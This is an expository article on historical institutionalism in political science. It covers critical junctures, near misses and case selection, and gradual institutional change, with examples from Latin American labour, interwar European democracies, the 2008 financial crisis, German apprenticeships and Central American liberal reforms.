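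Contingency would also help researchers rule out a common cause. Suppose powerful landowners push governments to repress unions and also make later coups more likely. Countries that repressed their unions would then have more coups, even if the repression did not cause them. If chance had determined which governments repressed unions, the landowners could not explain the pattern. But Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, report David Waldner's objection that writing contingency into the definition of a critical juncture does not solve this problem. Researchers still have to look for a common cause. In the same volume, Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts treat contingency as a matter of degree. They call a juncture "generative" if choices shaped the outcome more than earlier conditions did, and "activating" if earlier conditions mattered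 more.

Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, warns against settling the question before looking at the evidence. He mainly criticizes what he calls the "inevitability framework", the view that once an event has happened, its probability can only have been 1. People don't usually reason this way. Baseball fans argue after a game about which hits were lucky, and commanders want to know whether a successful mission nearly failed. A researcher who adopts the framework can never discover that an outcome was a close call. Assuming that every juncture was wide open is the opposite mistake. Dunning's advice fits well with Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, under which choices can matter much more than usual without being entirely free.

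Some of the dispute disappears if one separates a long juncture from the short events within it. The wars that Schenoni studied in nineteenth-century Latin America lasted at least two years and destroyed at least half of the loser's forces. Structure explains well why every government involved came under pressure to raise taxes and suppress revolts, but luck partly determined who won. Victory made the wartime coalitions and policies look right, while defeat discredited them, and losing states had less railway and less revenue per head for more than twenty years. Each war was a long juncture, and its result was what García-Montoya and Mahoney call a critical event, one that is both contingent and causally important.

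### Organised labour in Brazil and Argentina

Collier and Collier's study of Latin American labour shows how the criteria work together. The institution they examine is the set of ties between unions, political parties and the state. Their proposed juncture is the state's first sustained attempt to shape organised labour, which they call the "incorporation period". It ran from 1930 to 1945 in Brazil, under Getúlio Vargas, and from 1943 to 1955 in Argentina, mostly under Juan Perón. Vargas mainly wanted to control workers and keep them out of politics, while Perón mobilised them.

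Even the dates of a critical juncture can be disputed. Some specialists think that incorporation in Argentina began in the 1930s, before Perón, which would mean that he continued the juncture rather than started it. Collier and Munck say that the evidence, on balance, went against this view.

Both countries had seen strikes, radical unions and anxious debate among the elite about the "social question" of what to do with the new working class. The eight countries in the study differed in how much landowners controlled rural workers and influenced the state. Collier and Collier found that these differences substantially matched the type of incorporation, which makes them likely critical antecedents.

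The permissive conditions were the 1930 revolution in Brazil and the 1943 military coup in Argentina, which each removed an established governing elite. The productive condition was what the new rulers wanted from workers. Vargas made unions register with a labour ministry that could remove their leaders, and later funded them through a compulsory tax on wages. Perón, as the military government's labour secretary, needed a following of his own, so he backed the wage claims of friendly unions, and their members became his voters.

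Argentina and Brazil each came close to a different outcome. In October 1945, rival officers forced Perón out and arrested him, then released him after a huge workers' demonstration. Four months later, he won the presidency with just over half the vote. If the officers had not released him, Argentina would still have had strong unions, but probably not unions loyal to Perón's party. Brazil's constitution of 1934 promised workers a choice between rival unions. Vargas ended that prospect with a coup in November 1937, two months before the country was due to elect his successor.

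Collier and Munck count Argentina's pattern of political instability as a stable legacy. After the army overthrew Perón in 1955, most workers stayed loyal to him. The army would not let his supporters govern, and nobody else could govern securely without them. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell called this an "impossible game". Governments kept falling for much the same reason.

In Brazil, the answer depends on the institution. The compulsory union tax survived two returns to democracy and a military dictatorship, and ended only in 2017. It therefore lasted 72 years after a 15-year juncture, a ratio, or leverage, of almost 5. The party system that emerged in 1945 lasted until the generals abolished it in 1965, a leverage of 1.3. Both are far below the leverage of 144 for January 1933, when one month preceded twelve years of Nazi rule. The junctures in the study lasted between 9 and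 23 years, which is long enough for constraints to return. It is also uncertain when the legacy ended. Roberts (2017), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, recalls his graduate students debating in 1994 whether it was already over.

International events are a rival explanation, because the Second World War and the early Cold War disrupted politics across Latin America in the 1940s. Ruth Berins Collier compared the two explanations in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Venezuela. According to Collier and Munck, she found that events abroad affected when and how intensely countries changed but did not divert them from their domestic paths.

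The landowners' power is harder to rule out as an earlier cause. If it shaped how governments treated unions in the 1930s, it may also have directly shaped the coups of the 1960s. The case for a critical juncture in Brazil and Argentina is therefore mixed. There is good evidence that the choices could easily have gone the other way and that their results lasted, but weaker evidence that the period was short and that no older cause produced both the choices and their legacy.

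### A checklist

If a claim fails on any of the first four questions, the period it describes was probably not a critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense. The other questions help to judge how strong the claim is.

1. Which institution is the claim about, and which outcome does it try to explain?
2. Did people's choices affect that outcome more during the period than before and after it?
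3. Would the change have come soon anyway, because pressure had been building for a long time?
4. Was the period short compared with the effects it is supposed to have had?
5. What loosened the constraints, and what then determined the outcome?
6. Which other options did the decision-makers seriously consider, and how close did they come to choosing one?
7. What would probably have happened in the next few years if they had?
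8. What kept the result in place once the period was over?
9. Could some older condition explain both the choice and the legacy?

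## What do we learn from crises that changed nothing?

Researchers usually look for a critical juncture by starting with an institution that exists today and working back to the moment when people could have chosen differently. This method overlooks near misses, which are crises in which lasting change was possible and people seriously considered replacing an institution, but kept or restored the old one.

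Capoccia and Kelemen count near misses as critical junctures. If people are free to choose, they can choose to keep the old order. Suppose a parliament votes by 101 to 100 to keep the monarchy. It would be odd to call that vote critical only if one member had switched sides and the republic had won.

Capoccia and Kelemen point out that many other scholars define critical junctures by their outcome. Collier and Collier, for example, require significant change, which rules out near misses. This rule is practical because a new constitution is easy to observe, whereas historians have to infer that a country nearly adopted one. Without the rule, they could end up calling any tense period a juncture.

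The dispute matters less than it seems to, partly because a near miss can leave a legacy. Capoccia includes narrowly missed change among the events that can shape institutions for a long time. For example, a government that survives an uprising may keep the emergency laws it passed to defeat the rebels. Researchers also need these cases, whatever they call them, to find out why other crises did bring change.

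### Divided elites in twenty crises

Suppose that 5 of 20 crises brought lasting change, and that the governing elite was divided in all 5 and in 12 of the other 15. A divided elite was then not enough to bring lasting change, but someone who studied only the 5 would probably conclude that it was decisive.

| | Lasting change | No lasting change | Total | Share with change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
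| Divided elite | 5 | 12 | 17 | 29% |
| United elite | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| All crises | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |

The elite was divided in all 5 crises that led to change, but also in 12 of the 15 that did not, so knowing that it was divided raises the chance of change only from 25 to 29 per cent. Even if division had no effect, there would be a 40 per cent chance that all 5 changes fell among the 17 divided cases. If the 5 successful cases had been the same but only 2 of the other 15 crises had had a divided elite, change would have followed in 5 of the 7 divided cases, or 71 per cent, and the chance of such a pattern by luck would have been about 1 in 740.

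This error is a form of selection bias, in which the way researchers choose their cases distorts the pattern they find. Collier and Mahoney note in *Insights and Pitfalls* that political scientists who study a few cases in depth have received stern warnings about it.

The 12 crises without change don't prove that division is irrelevant. None of the 3 united elites presided over lasting change, so division might be necessary for it, though 3 cases are too few to tell. The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon makes a similar point about Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*. Skocpol compared France, Russia and China, which had social revolutions, with England, Prussia and Japan, which did not. Barbara Geddes questioned Skocpol's claim that foreign threats help to cause revolutions. Sekhon replies that Geddes's evidence is compelling only if a threat must be a necessary or sufficient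 cause. If a threat just makes revolution more likely, one has to compare how often revolutions happen with and without it.

### Democracies that survived between the wars

Capoccia's *Defending Democracy* applied this kind of comparison to interwar Europe. Scholars had often compared the democracies that collapsed, but they tended to attribute the survival of the others to social and cultural conditions. Capoccia asked whether politicians' decisions had also mattered.

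Capoccia ranked eleven democracies by the peak share of lower-house seats that extremist parties held between 1919 and 1939. He counted a party as extremist if it opposed either pluralist democracy or the territorial unity of the state. Among the ten democracies that survived their internal challenges, Czechoslovakia and Finland had faced some of the strongest, with extremists holding about a third of the seats. In Belgium they held just under a quarter. He compared these three countries with Germany and Italy, where democracy fell.

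He paid most attention to what he called border parties, the moderate parties ideologically closest to the extremists. A border party loses voters to its extremist neighbour, and it can respond by joining the other democratic parties against the extremists or by seeking an alliance with the extremists. The government has a stable majority and can act if the border party stays with the democratic parties, but it may be paralysed if the party defects.

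Belgium's border party was the Catholic Party. Rex, an authoritarian movement that had grown out of Catholic politics, won about 11 per cent of the seats in May 1936, a few months after its creation. Part of the Catholic Party wanted an alliance with Rex, but the leadership kept to a coalition with the Liberals and Socialists. After the parties had failed for a month to form a government, King Leopold III summoned the leaders of their factions and pressed them to agree, which they did within two days. In April 1937 Léon Degrelle, the leader of Rex, engineered a by-election in Brussels to show that he was still gaining support. The prime minister stood against him, even the Communists declined to field a candidate, and Degrelle lost badly.

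Finnish democracy came closer to collapse. From the end of 1929, the far-right Lapua Movement used violence against the Communists and forced parliament to pass harsh laws against them. Many moderate politicians tolerated this at first. The Agrarian Party, the main centre party, broke with the movement only in 1931, once the Communists had disappeared from public life. When Lapua launched an armed uprising in early 1932, President Svinhufvud used his powers under the anti-Communist laws to put it down, and the army chief resisted pressure from within the army not to suppress it.

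In Czechoslovakia, the main threat was a German nationalist party with close ties to Nazi Germany. The right wing of the Agrarian Party, then the country's largest, hoped to use the German party to build a new majority without the Social Democrats. President Masaryk could have banned the German party before the 1935 election but chose not to, expecting that seats in parliament would moderate it. It won about two thirds of the Sudeten German vote and more votes than any other party in the country. Democracy survived Masaryk's miscalculation because he, his successor Edvard Beneš and the Agrarian politician Milan Hodža held the governing coalition together. It lasted until foreign powers began to dismember the country in 1938.

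Italian and German politicians made the opposite choices. Many Italian Liberals and Conservatives allied with the Fascists in 1921 and 1924, believing they would be the senior partners. In October 1922, King Victor Emmanuel III refused to declare a state of siege against the Fascist insurrection and then made Mussolini prime minister. In Germany, the National Conservatives moved to the extreme right after 1928, and from 1930 the centrist parties governed by President Hindenburg's decrees rather than with a parliamentary majority.

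Capoccia concludes that a stable coalition of democratic parties can defeat even a strong extremist challenge, especially if it combines repression with efforts to win back the extremists' supporters. Beneš, for example, toured the German-speaking regions and directed more public spending to them.

Germany had a law for the protection of the republic and decrees against political violence and propaganda, but it lacked a democratic coalition strong enough to pursue a consistent strategy. Someone who studied only the democracies that survived might conclude that laws against extremism had saved them, because Finland and Czechoslovakia had the most elaborate such laws of all the countries in the ranking.

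The comparison has limits. A border party may be more likely to defect where extremists are stronger, so the extremists' strength could explain both the defection and the collapse. After 1932, Germany's democratic parties could not have formed a majority even if they had all agreed. Capoccia also left out countries where the government, the king or the army ended democracy from above, including most of Eastern Europe's new democracies. In Austria, the government first acted against the Nazis and Communists and then eliminated all other opposition. His finding therefore applies to democracies whose own governments were still willing to defend them.

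### The financial crisis of 2008

In the ten months after April 2008, world trade, industrial production and share prices fell faster than they had at the start of the Great Depression. Many people, including the political economist Eric Helleiner, expected governments to rebuild the rules of global finance, as they had done at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944. Five years later he had changed his mind, and *The Status Quo Crisis* (Helleiner 2014) examined four developments that had raised hopes of such reform.

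During the global financial crisis, the heads of government of the G20, a group of the world's major economies, decided to start meeting in person. In April 2009 they announced a $1.1 trillion support programme. But the most important international rescue came from the US Federal Reserve, which lent dollars to foreign central banks. These loans peaked at almost $600 billion in late 2008, and the Federal Reserve had arranged them all before the G20 leaders first met.

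Many analysts also expected the dollar to lose its place as the world's main currency, since the crisis had begun in the United States. Instead the dollar rose in the summer of 2008, because investors considered it safe and foreign banks needed it to cover their losses. Its rivals also had problems. The euro ran into a debt crisis in 2010, and China would not lift the financial controls that kept foreigners from using its currency freely.

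Regulation changed only slightly more. Governments agreed to make banks hold more capital, but set the minimum low and still let large banks use their own models to calculate how much they needed. They also created a Financial Stability Board, which the US Treasury secretary called a "fourth pillar" of the world economy, alongside the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The board had no formal power. It could impose sanctions only if all its members agreed, so each member could veto sanctions against itself.

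Helleiner attributes these results mainly to the power and choices of the United States, and partly to Europe's weakness and China's caution. Increasing returns may have contributed. New international bodies are hard to set up, so governments in a hurry built on existing ones. The G20 finance ministers had been meeting since 1999, and the Financial Stability Board was a reformed version of an older forum.

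Not everyone reads the crisis this way. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that existing institutions responded quickly and robustly, and preserved or improved on what was there before. If so, governments may have kept the old arrangements partly because they worked. The economist Ilene Grabel, whom Polychroniou interviewed for *Global Financial Governance Ten Years After the Crisis*, thinks a good deal did change. How much changed also depends on the institution. Helleiner grants that the financial systems of Iceland and the eurozone changed in major ways.

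Helleiner anticipates the objection that five years was too soon to judge. He replies that the 1929 crash transformed global finance within five years, as the gold standard collapsed and rival currency blocs replaced it.

The 2008 crisis is less clearly a near miss, because predictions of change do not show that change was possible. French and British officials proposed a strong global regulator, and China and France wanted the IMF to issue more of an international reserve asset that could compete with the dollar. But the United States could veto major IMF reforms throughout the crisis, and many governments opposed giving up control over their own banks. The best argument that the outcome was open comes from Helleiner, who thinks a much deeper crisis might have forced governments into more radical reforms if the Federal Reserve had not lent so freely or if the dollar had crashed.

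### Crises that open nothing

A crisis can leave an institution unchanged for two reasons. The old constraints may never have loosened, which means that what Soifer calls permissive conditions were absent. Or the constraints may have loosened without anything pushing events towards a new outcome, which means that what he calls productive conditions were absent. Since each type of condition can be present or absent, there are four possible combinations.

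| Permissive conditions | Productive conditions | Expected outcome | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Major change, which lasts if something reinforces it | Germany in January 1933 |
| Present | Absent | A near miss, after which the old order returns | Belgium in 1936–37 |
| Absent | Present | Small changes within the old constraints | The slow spread of China's currency abroad after 2009 |
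| Absent | Absent | Stability | An uneventful year in a settled democracy |

If the outcome is the end of democracy in Belgium, the missing productive condition was an alliance between the Catholics and Rex. But the Catholic leaders' refusal to form one also had large effects, since it helped set Belgium on a different course from Italy. Someone explaining why the two countries diverged would count that refusal as a productive condition. For the same reason, Collier and Collier, who compare countries, could include Belgium in a study of how European democracies diverged, even though its own institutions survived.

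### Choosing the cases that did not change

Most times and places without a revolution do not help explain why revolutions happen. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz 2004) proposes that researchers include a case where an outcome did not occur only if it could have occurred. The United States in 1900 had no social revolution and was in no danger of one, so we learn little from it about what prevents revolutions.

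Ignoring this rule can make a weak cause look strong. If someone adds 80 quiet years to the 20 crises, all with a united elite and no prospect of change, then change occurs in 5 of 100 cases overall, but still in 29 per cent of those with a divided elite. Division now seems to make change almost six times as likely as it is on average, although the added years provide no new evidence about crises.

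The principle is hard to apply because possibility is a matter of degree, and judging it requires some idea of what causes the outcome. A researcher who believes that only divided elites ever lose power might exclude every united elite as irrelevant, leaving none to compare with the divided ones. It helps to choose cases by a measure that does not depend on how the crisis ended, as Capoccia did by using the seats extremists held.

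Near misses are also hard to find, because a rejected draft constitution may lie unread in an archive, whereas an adopted one gives historians a date to investigate. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore recommend looking forward from the crisis as well as back from the result, by reconstructing what people at the time thought might happen. Comparing countries helps too, since a revolution in one country is a reason to check whether its neighbours came close to having one. But witnesses can be unreliable, because leaders who put down a revolt have reason to exaggerate the danger and politicians who thought of joining it have reason to keep quiet.

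Even when researchers set out to include near misses, overlooking some of them biases the results. Suppose that 5 crises under a divided elite led to change and 12 did not, so the true chance of change was 5/17, or 29 per cent. If historians found only 4 of those 12, they would calculate the chance as 5/9, or 56 per cent.

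## Can institutions be transformed without a critical juncture?

An institution can change a great deal without any one crisis. In 1900 the British House of Lords was a mostly hereditary chamber that could veto legislation. A Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative government began appointing members for life in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. By then the Lords had started to gain a reputation for defending civil liberties. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), use this history to argue that small steps can add up to a transformation. Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen had complained in 2005 that scholars of rich democracies tended to understate such changes or dismiss them all as minor adjustments.

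Gradual change is possible partly because no rule can cover every situation, and the people who apply a rule often didn't write it. In 1964, for example, the US Congress created a commission against job discrimination but, as a compromise, gave it very little power. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on the political scientist Robert Lieberman, recount that the result was one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world.

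Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four kinds of change:

- **Displacement:** new rules replace the old ones.
- **Layering:** people add new rules on top of the old ones or beside them.
- **Drift:** the rules stay the same, but their effects change because circumstances have changed and nobody updates the rules.
- **Conversion:** the rules stay the same, but people reinterpret them and use them for a new purpose.

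### Replacing rules and adding to them

Displacement can be sudden, as in a revolution, but it is slow when new rules compete with the old ones for followers. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of markets in China. In the late 1970s the state still told farms and factories what to produce and at what price. It then let farm households sell whatever they grew beyond a fixed quota, and in the mid-1980s it gave state factories a similar right. Production outside the quotas grew much faster than production within them, and by the mid-1990s buyers and sellers set most prices.

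American retirement accounts are an example of layering. Many conservatives wanted private savings to replace at least part of Social Security, but the programme was too popular to attack directly. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, describes how they encouraged a private system beside it instead. In 1974 Congress created tax-favoured retirement accounts for workers who had no pension from their employer, and in the early 1980s it opened them to all workers. In 1981 a benefits expert persuaded the tax authorities that workers could also save part of their wages under section 401(k), a clause Congress had added to the tax code in 1978 with little debate. Employers rushed to offer such plans. By 1998 these private accounts held assets equal to almost a third of American GDP.

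Two conservative writers argued in 1983 that voters would accept Social Security reform only once a "parallel system" of private accounts existed. That has proved only partly right. Most employers no longer design their pensions around Social Security, but the programme survived, and President George W. Bush's 2005 campaign to move part of it into private accounts failed.

### Drift in American health insurance

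By the 1990s many scholars believed that the welfare state had largely withstood its opponents. Pierson had found that even Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher left the basic structure of social policy in place. Hacker accepts that most American programmes escaped radical cuts, but he asks how much of the risk in people's lives they still covered.

Most Americans of working age got health insurance through an employer, with a large tax subsidy. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a little-noticed clause that exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer paid the medical bills directly instead of buying insurance. Large firms switched to such plans, which shared costs only among their own workers. Insurers were left with the smaller firms and tried to avoid customers likely to be expensive, so people with chronic illnesses found it harder to get coverage.

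Medical costs meanwhile rose much faster than typical wages. The share of workers with insurance from their own employer fell from 66 to 54 per cent between 1979 and 1998, though no law had taken that insurance away. Among the lowest-paid fifth, it fell by more than a third, from almost 42 per cent to just over 26 per cent.

Rising costs would have put pressure on employers under any government. Hacker calls the result political because some people proposed updating the rules and others stopped them. Employers lobbied to keep the 1974 clause. When President Bill Clinton proposed health insurance for everyone in 1993, employers, insurers and conservatives fought the plan, and it never passed. The conservative strategist William Kristol warned Republicans that the plan would restore the Democrats' reputation as protectors of the middle class.

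Without this evidence, drift would mean little more than that the world changes. Hacker concedes that some drift is unintended. He also reports that Clinton's opponents succeeded by playing on people's fear of losing the insurance they already had. Attachment to the existing system therefore helped make it less effective. The feedback that makes a rule hard to repeal can also make it hard to update, so a well-protected rule may be especially likely to drift when circumstances change. Drift can be reversed, however. Congress passed a large expansion of health insurance in 2010, sixteen years after the Clinton plan failed.

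### Conversion in German apprenticeships

In Germany, many young people learn a trade by working in a firm while attending a vocational school. Unions and employers are equally represented on the boards that set the rules for training in firms. Thelen (2003), in *Institutions and Social Change*, traces this system to an 1897 law with almost the opposite aim. The imperial government feared the socialist labour movement and wanted to strengthen independent craftsmen as a conservative counterweight. The law required craft firms to join regional chambers, which supervised apprenticeships and certified skills. The Social Democrats opposed it.

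The law affected unions in a way its drafters had not planned. British craft unions tried to limit the number of apprentices to keep skilled labour scarce. German unions had little hope of doing this because the chambers already controlled certification, so skilled workers joined industry-wide unions. As more union members held the chambers' certificates, the unions came to value the system, and by 1919 they were demanding a share in running it.

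Large engineering firms also wanted the power to certify apprentices. Some had opened their own training workshops in the 1890s, but many apprentices and their parents preferred craft apprenticeships because the firms could not issue certificates. In 1908 the engineering industry set up a committee to promote industrial training, and over the following years it pressed for its own certification powers.

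After the First World War, unions and engineering firms agreed on the outline of a reform, but the craft chambers opposed it and much of the rest of industry was indifferent or hostile. The unions made progress through wage bargaining instead. In 1920, 2.6 per cent of the metalworkers' union's agreements regulated apprenticeship, and in 1930, 45.7 per cent did. Industry created its own certificates in 1935, under the Nazis, and a decree of 1938 gave industrial apprenticeships the same legal standing as craft ones. Unions gained their formal role after the Second World War, by which time certified training in firms had survived two lost wars, a dictatorship and a foreign occupation.

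Meskill (2013), in *Punctuated Equilibria*, disputes Thelen's account of how the system began. A liberal trade code of 1869 had removed most controls on apprenticeship. Masters then used apprentices as cheap labour, and apprentices left early for factory wages. Drawing on the historian Hal Hansen, Meskill argues that the 1897 law was mainly an attempt to solve this economic problem. If so, the system was meant to produce skilled workers from the start, and its purpose changed less than Thelen suggests. Its supporters did change, since unions now help run a system that the socialists once opposed.

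### Predicting the kind of change

Mahoney and Thelen predict which kind of change will happen from two conditions. One is veto power, the ability of the institution's defenders to block changes. The other is discretion, the freedom that officials, judges or employers have in interpreting and enforcing the rules.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto power** | Layering | Drift |
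| **Weak veto power** | Displacement | Conversion |

If the defenders are weak and the rules are precise, opponents gain little by reinterpreting them, but nobody can stop opponents from replacing the rules, so the result is displacement.

Institutional rules are easier to reinterpret than to replace if they are vague and their defenders are weak. In the early 1980s, for example, France's Socialist government passed laws to strengthen trade unions. In a case of conversion, employers used ambiguities in those laws to promote company-level bodies that competed with the unions.

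Strong defenders of precise rules can prevent repeal and reinterpretation, but they may not be able to prevent additions. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop voluntary private pensions from spreading alongside them.

When an institution's defenders are strong but its rules leave much discretion, opponents can let it decay, because the defenders can veto a new law but cannot force anyone to enforce an existing one. American workplace safety rules, for instance, have protected workers much better under some presidents than others, although the law was the same.

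The American minimum wage is a good test of the table because the law sets it as a sum of money, which leaves almost no discretion. Only Congress can change it, and opponents there have many chances to block a bill. The table therefore predicts layering. Some states did add higher minimum wages of their own, but the main change was drift. Congress left the national minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, and inflation reduced its value by roughly 30 per cent.

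One of Mahoney and Thelen's examples of drift raises the same difficulty. As Japanese people moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democrats neglected to move parliamentary seats there too, which kept rural votes worth more than urban ones. This did not depend on anyone's discretion in applying the electoral law. The table seems to combine lax enforcement, which requires discretion, with failure to update a rule, which does not.

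Hacker had published an earlier version of the table that differs in every cell. He expects drift where Mahoney and Thelen expect layering, conversion where they expect drift, layering where they expect displacement, and formal revision where they expect conversion. The conditions also differ slightly, because Hacker combines discretion with the weakness of an institution's supporters, but his version fits the American cases better. It correctly predicts drift in the minimum wage and conversion of the anti-discrimination commission, which had powerful opponents in Congress and a loosely worded mandate.

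Hacker's version also explains layering better, since adding a programme usually takes a new law. Congress expanded private retirement accounts mainly when Republicans had gained power in Washington, in the early 1980s, the late 1990s and the early 2000s. But a few American cases, some of which Hacker used to develop his argument, cannot show that his table works elsewhere.

### Was the change really gradual?

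Critics can object that the four categories overlap. By Mahoney and Thelen's definitions, the arrival of life members in the House of Lords was layering, the removal of most hereditary members was partial displacement, and the chamber's new role looks like conversion. German apprenticeships also underwent layering when industry built its own training system beside the craft one. The labels are more useful for describing single steps than whole histories, and researchers who use them this way can ask, for example, whether layering tends to make later displacement more likely.

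Another objection is that gradual transformation is easy to find in hindsight. Any institution that has lasted a century will have changed in some respects, and a researcher can always call those respects essential. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, warns that the choice between "transformative" and "bounded" change can become a matter of definition. The German training system, for example, has changed little since 1897 if its essence is certified training in firms, but fundamentally if its essence is who controls that training.

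Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what would count as a transformation. Hacker's measure is better than most in this respect, because the share of workers with health insurance could have risen or stayed the same. Studying institutions that faced similar pressures but did not change would also help.

Some changes that look gradual from a distance were abrupt at the time. The 1911 law that limited the House of Lords' powers followed a constitutional crisis with two general elections in one year and a threat to appoint hundreds of new peers. Meskill similarly finds that most of Germany's progress in industrial training came in three bursts (1907–12, 1925–29 and 1934–39). In the mid-1920s, a stable currency exposed German exporters to tougher competition, and many industrialists quickly decided that their future lay in high-quality goods made by skilled workers.

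Meskill's bursts show that the pace was uneven, but they are weaker evidence for critical junctures. Together they cover 17 of the 43 years from 1897 to 1939, a large share for periods that are supposed to be exceptional. None coincided with the fall of a regime, although the last began a year after the Nazis took power. Each also extended the 1897 model instead of replacing it.

The opposite mistake is to credit a juncture with changes that were already under way. Brazil created a universal health service run largely by local governments around the time it returned to democracy in the 1980s. Tulia Falleti, whose research Mahoney and Thelen describe, found that reformers had spent years building local health services inside the military government's system. The transition may have helped them, but it did not produce the new system by itself.

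### Gradual change within limits

Capoccia has a deeper worry about theories of gradual change. If people can always bend an institution to their purposes, the institution explains very little. He accepts that both gradual and abrupt change are common, and tries to identify what allows defenders to resist gradual pressure. Defenders can rely on a shared idea that the institution has made official, such as who counts as a skilled worker. People who ignore or reinterpret the rules then face disapproval as well as legal penalties. Defenders can also control the timing of reform. A government that decides when parliament will debate a proposal can wait until the public has lost interest and the reformers' coalition has broken up.

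Gradual change and critical junctures are compatible if a juncture limits what can happen later and smaller steps determine what happens within those limits. Much of Thelen's evidence fits this view. After 1897, craftsmen, industrialists and unions argued over who should certify skills, but they largely took it for granted that firms would do the training. In Sweden, socialist unions distrusted training by employers and preferred schools. German unions could have taken the same position in 1919, when Germany had the most developed public vocational schools anywhere, but they asked firms to train more apprentices.

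One would still need evidence that the government could realistically have chosen otherwise to show that 1897 was a critical juncture. The American law of 1974 raises a different problem. For decades, its clause on health plans restricted what the states could do, much as an obscure article of the Treaty of Rome shaped European law, but hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time. If such clauses count as junctures, historians who look for junctures only in times of crisis will miss some of the most important ones.

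## Why do some institutions provoke a backlash or wear away from within?

Sometimes an institution's own effects create the pressure to change it. A land law may leave peasants landless until they revolt, and a peace agreement may make a city so rich that rival families fight to control it. Mahoney distinguishes two kinds of sequence. In a self-reinforcing sequence, an institution strengthens the conditions that keep it in place, as Europe's Catholic parties did through their unions and newspapers. In a reactive sequence, each event provokes the next, often as a backlash, and the outcome can differ greatly from the starting point.

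### Land and revolt in Central America

In *Liberalismo radical, reformista y frustrado*, the Spanish version of a 2001 article, Mahoney (2011) asks why five neighbouring countries with a shared colonial past had such different governments in the twentieth century. He traces the differences to the liberal reforms of roughly 1870 to 1930, which began earlier in Costa Rica. Liberal leaders in all five countries wanted to turn communal land into private farms growing export crops, but their policies differed in how much land they privatised, how large the farms they favoured were, and how much force they used to obtain labour. Mahoney scores the policies from 1 to 3 on each of these.

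| Country | Land | Farm size | Force | Total | Reforms | Later government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Carried out | Military rule, 1954–86 |
| El Salvador | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Carried out | Military rule, 1948–79 |
| Nicaragua | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Cut short | Traditional dictatorship, 1936–79 |
| Honduras | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Cut short | Traditional dictatorship, 1932–82 |
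| Costa Rica | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Carried out | Democracy since 1949 |

US intervention cut the reforms short in Nicaragua and Honduras. The state and the landowning class stayed weak in both countries, and their rulers kept using patronage to win support.

In Guatemala, the liberals distributed almost a million hectares of communal land as private plots between 1871 and 1883, and President Justo Rufino Barrios revived a colonial system of forced labour. El Salvador abolished communal landholding altogether. The presidents of both countries built up their armies mainly to stay in power, but the armies also kept order in the coffee districts. The sequence was self-reinforcing at first, because soldiers enabled large estates to expand, and the growing number of poor and landless peasants gave the government more reason to keep soldiers there.

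El Salvador and Guatemala both later experienced a backlash. Salvadoran peasants rebelled in 1932, government forces killed about 30,000 of them, and the military began to govern in its own right. In the 1940s, urban protests weakened the military dictator, which persuaded the officers that the army should rule as an institution rather than through one man. In Guatemala, reformers who governed from 1944 to 1954 tried to redistribute land and power in the countryside. The army turned against President Jacobo Arbenz, and decades of military rule followed.

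Costa Rica had no comparable revolt. Its conservatives were weak, so the liberals had less need for an army and sought the support of small farmers instead. In the 1840s, only 11 of 89 coffee farms on the central plateau were larger than about 87 acres. The coffee elite made more of its money from lending, processing and trade than from land. It could split into rival factions without fearing a peasant revolution, and the army never became the main enforcer of order in the countryside.

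The political scientist Deborah Yashar places the decisive period later, in the 1940s and 1950s, when Guatemala and Costa Rica had different coalitions for and against reform. Mahoney finds her account of those two countries fairly convincing. But he points out that El Salvador's reform movement of the 1940s was moderate, like Costa Rica's, yet the country ended up under military rule, like Guatemala. Moderate reform movements in Honduras and Nicaragua around 1944 did not change how those countries were governed either. These cases are a good reason to look further back than the 1940s. It is less clear how free the liberals were to choose. Costa Rica at first had neither a class of large planters nor enough labourers to work plantations, so part of its later democracy may be a legacy of conditions older than the liberal reforms.

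### Is a chain of reactions path dependent?

The management scholars Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch object that reactive sequences are not path dependence. In a reactive sequence, each event causes the next, as happens throughout history, but the path need not become more rewarding or harder to leave.

Mahoney's definition is narrower than this objection suggests. In the passages that *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes, he requires the chain to start with contingent events, which earlier conditions cannot explain, and then to unfold more or less deterministically. But political reactions are seldom so predictable. The CIA helped overthrow Arbenz, and Mahoney can say only that a coup would have been likely even without its help.

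The critics are right if path dependence means that reversal grows harder with time. Central America still fits that definition because plantations and armies strengthened each other, not because one event provoked another. Those reactions explain when the military took power and what kind of regime it set up.

### How success can undermine cooperation

An institution can also weaken without provoking a backlash. Game theorists call an institution self-enforcing if nobody would gain by breaking its rules while everyone else keeps them. This explains stability well, but it seems to imply that only an outside event can bring change. Greif and Laitin (2004) address this problem in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* by pointing out that an institution gradually alters background conditions such as wealth, military strength and identity. They call these conditions "quasi-parameters",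 because one can treat them as fixed when asking why people obey a rule today but not when asking whether they will obey it in fifty years.

An institution is self-reinforcing if the changes it causes make its rule worth obeying in a wider range of situations, and self-undermining if they narrow that range.

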